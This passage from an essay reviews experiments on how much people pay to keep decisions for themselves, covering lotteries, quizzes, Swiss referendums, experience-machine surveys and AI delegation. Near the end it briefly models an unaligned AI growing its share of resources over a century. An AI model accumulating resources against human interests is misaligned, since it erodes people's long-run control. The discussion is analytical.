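People who keep running their own towns when an AI could run them better get practice at governing but worse results. They may also value running the towns for its own sake, and economists have tried to measure how much people will give up to make decisions themselves. In the main experiments, participants gave up an average of about 5% to 17% of what was at stake to keep control of a decision, though a sizeable minority paid to give up control.

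### Paying to keep a decision

People usually keep decisions for themselves because they expect to decide better than anyone else would, or at least more in their own interest. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed a two-part experiment to separate this motive from the wish to make the decision for its own sake.

In the first part, participants in Zurich played in pairs, as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the right to decide chose one of two projects and how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost that person more. The principal held the right at first. She said what she would do if she kept it, and named the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand it over. If the agent's effort reached that minimum, the agent's decision counted. At that minimum, she found keeping the right and giving it up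 equally attractive.

In money terms, each option was a lottery with known chances and prizes. In the second part, the principals saw the same lotteries as plain gambles, and the experimenters found out what sure sum each principal would accept in place of each one. Suppose a principal valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 and the lottery from delegating at 115. She had treated the two options as equally good in the first part, so keeping control must have been worth 15 to her. Her dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because it affects both valuations. Overconfidence and distrust of the agent can't easily explain it either, because she knew the chances in both cases.

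On average, the gamble under delegation was worth 16.7% more than the one under control. This premium was positive for a large majority of principals, and it was larger in money terms when the stakes were higher. But the decision also affected the agent's pay, so some principals may have been giving up money to influence someone else's earnings.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also separately estimated the chances of each. If they had cared only about money, those estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

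The estimates matter because many people are overconfident about their own chances. The 2012 version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with hypothetical players who cared only about money and had accurate beliefs. Participants were 20% more likely than these players to choose control, but only about a third of that difference had to come from a preference for control. Overconfidence explained some of the rest. A researcher who observed the bets without asking about beliefs could have estimated the premium at up to three times its actual size.

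A newer experiment removes skill and effort. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first offered each participant ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting the top prize of one until the participant liked both equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to pick between those two lotteries instead of leaving the pick to a stranger who earned the same either way. Since the participant liked both equally, the stranger couldn't make a bad choice.

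The 1,422 participants would give up 67 points on average to choose for themselves, or 5% of the 1,350 points they could expect to win. The median was only 12 points, or less than 1%. About 54% would give up points to choose, 19% would give up nothing either way, and 27% would give up points to have the stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of their expected winnings on average, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 9%. The overall average of 5% describes hardly anyone because it combines people with opposite preferences.

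The amounts were tiny. Sixty-seven points were worth less than seven pence, and people may be less careful with pennies than with a salary. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory with higher stakes, students would pay about 3% on average. This was not significantly different from the online result, but 3% of a laboratory payment is still a small amount of money.

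### Other people, chance and authorship

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the stranger. The average premium fell by half, though about 47% of participants would still pay to choose. If people were paying only to avoid randomness, the premium should not have fallen, because a coin is at least as random as a stranger. People seem to have been paying partly to keep another person out of the decision. Freundt and colleagues think they can't tell from their data how much of the premium comes from a wish to choose and how much from an attitude to chance.

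Other experimenters have found signs of the same motive. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Neri and Rommeswinkel as showing that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. The paper itself suggests that people want to be the ones who determine what happens to them. This could explain why participants in another experiment refused to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could alter its predictions slightly.

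If authorship is the motive, partial authorship may be enough. In an experiment by Estache and co-authors (2025), people solved tasks and chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer or a partner's. They showed the usual preference for their own answer, but the preference disappeared when the alternative was a random pick between the two answers, which gave them an even chance of being paid for their own work. This is encouraging for combining human and AI decisions, although the result would also fit people who dislike depending on one particular person.

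### Voting in Switzerland

Frey, Benz and Stutzer studied procedures that people live under for years, rather than laboratory decisions that last a few seconds. They used interviews with more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland in the early 1990s, where some cantons gave citizens much more power than others to launch initiatives and force referendums. People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for differences in income, work and family. Someone in Basel-Landschaft, where these rights were among the strongest, was about 11 percentage points more likely to report complete satisfaction than a similar person in Geneva, where they were among the weakest.

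Referendums might make people happier just by producing better policies. Foreign residents help test this, because they live under the same policies but can't vote on them. They too were more satisfied in the more democratic cantons, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. Frey and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit to citizens came from having the right to take part.

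Voters may, however, choose policies that suit citizens better than foreigners, in which case outcomes explain part of the difference between the two groups. The basic finding is also less secure than it looked, because in 2008 David Dorn and colleagues examined a later Swiss survey and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. The effect of direct democracy is hard to isolate with only 26 cantons, which also differ in language and religion.

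Frey and colleagues also point out that self-employed people tend to be more satisfied with their jobs than employees with similar pay and hours, apparently because nobody gives them orders. There is little other evidence about doing things for oneself, as opposed to choosing them, and this evidence is hard to turn into a premium. Freundt and colleagues warn that when researchers attribute whatever pay and other measured factors don't explain to a love of autonomy, they may also be counting errors in measuring those factors.

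### The experience machine in reverse

Surveys have also tested people's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that, by mistake, their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and that they could now stay or go back to reality.

When participants were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When they were told nothing about their real life, 46% stayed. When they were told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed. If contact with reality mattered most, nearly all of them would have left. Since half turned down the life in Monaco, many seem to have been attached to the life they knew, which supports the hedonists' reply to Nozick.

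In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's attachment to what is familiar. When he gave students a version of Nozick's original experience machine question, 84% refused the machine. He then described a stranger who had already spent about half his life in the machine and half outside it, and asked which would be better for the stranger from now on. 55% chose the machine. Respondents may care less about a stranger's contact with reality than about their own, but the change is too large to treat the 84% as a measure of how much people value reality.

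Either way, the surveys are weak evidence of how people would feel about a capable AI assistant, which is more like Nozick's result machine than his experience machine. People who would refuse the experience machine might welcome the assistant, and people content to stay plugged in might object to it if it left them nothing to do.

### When the AI does better

Experiments on delegating to AI resemble the decide-later plan more closely, but they are harder to interpret because people may refuse to delegate when they doubt that the AI is competent or knows what they want.

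*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) addressed the first doubt by telling participants how well the delegates performed. In two laboratory experiments, on hiring and forecasting, people could hand decisions to an AI and, separately, to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. So the premium persists when the delegate is a better AI, and distrust of machines probably isn't the main reason for it. In the coin-toss experiment, people also gave up a decision more readily when no other human would be making it.

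Many people want help with their decisions but still want to make them themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 243 people in groups of three to play three bargaining games, in which they traded coloured chips. In one game an AI adviser proposed moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own plans, and in the third players could let an AI delegate move for them, with no veto. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would prefer the adviser in future, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control".

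Only the groups with access to the delegate earned noticeably more than earlier groups without AI. The difference was about 16%, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The adviser's proposals were good, but players often changed or ignored them. The 44% is not good evidence that players would accept lower earnings to keep control, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI played better than people, so players may not have known they were giving anything up. Waiting for the AI's advice also took more than ten of the sixty seconds they had for each turn.

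People also want a veto outside games. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave participants the option of letting an algorithm set prices. Between 45% and 86% did so, and significantly more when they could override it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about tasks at work and in everyday life. They often favoured letting AI do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

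Some people give up control easily, at least over money. In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, found little general dislike of algorithms. People weighed control against results, but did so differently for financial and romantic decisions. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it just maximised expected winnings. Noticeably fewer accepted an algorithm that tried to work out what they would have chosen. Christiano's plan similarly has AI make the money and people say what they want.

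People also have a practical reason to be wary of an AI that guesses what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave an AI model either the 13 choices a person had already made between lotteries or that person's written instructions. Across 267 people, the AI matched 74% of their later choices when it had the earlier choices and 71% when it had the instructions. Some mismatches may have come from the participants' own inconsistency, and newer models may do better. But if an AI's choices differ from a person's about a quarter of the time, that person has a reason not to delegate even if they don't value choosing for its own sake. Participants were no better than chance at picking which version would serve them better, so letting people choose how an AI learns their wishes doesn't solve the problem.

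### What size of premium would matter

A premium for choosing justifies keeping a decision only when it is larger than the AI's advantage. Someone with a premium of 16.7% should keep a decision if an AI would get results 10% better than hers, and hand it over if the AI would do 30% better. If the AI could earn twice as much from the same resources, she would need a premium of 100% to keep managing them herself. The measured averages are all far below that. So for most people, liking control is not a good reason to keep AI from earning money on their behalf, especially when a rival's AI is earning money too.

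The AI's advantage will sometimes be small, as it might be in choosing books for a town library. A premium of 5% could then be enough for people to keep many such decisions, with little loss of long-run influence. Suppose again that an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and earns 5% a year. If people give up a twentieth of their own returns to keep choosing for themselves, the AI's share rises to about 1.3% in a century. If they give up a sixth, it rises to about 2.2%. These figures assume that people keep only the decisions where the AI's advantage is modest. If they insisted on managing all their investments against a much better investor, their losses would depend on how good that investor was, not on how much they had been willing to give up.

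We can't use the experiments to set the premium for the things people care about most. Freundt and colleagues' design works because they made sure participants didn't mind which lottery they got, but a father does mind who brings up his daughter. He might refuse to hand her over to an AI for any sum, in which case no advantage in the AI's parenting would be large enough for him. Yet he might gladly let a doctor decide on her treatment. Online participants paid a 5% premium to pick a lottery, but it would be wrong to apply that figure to every decision in his life.

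What people will pay for is also an imperfect guide to what is good for them. The people who let gift certificates expire had wanted the longer deadline, and people can cling to a decision that makes them miserable. On Bradford's view of achievement, difficult things can also be worth doing even for people who would pay to avoid them. The 27% who paid a stranger to choose may be right about what suits them, or they may dislike choosing because they have had too little practice at it.

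This variety among people affects how they carry out the decide-later plan. Where each person can have a separate arrangement, an AI can ask her which decisions she wants to keep and take over the rest. But a town needs one arrangement for everybody. Handing its government to an AI would stop residents from voting even if they wanted to, while keeping elections would let those who dislike deciding stay at home, though some may resent being asked.
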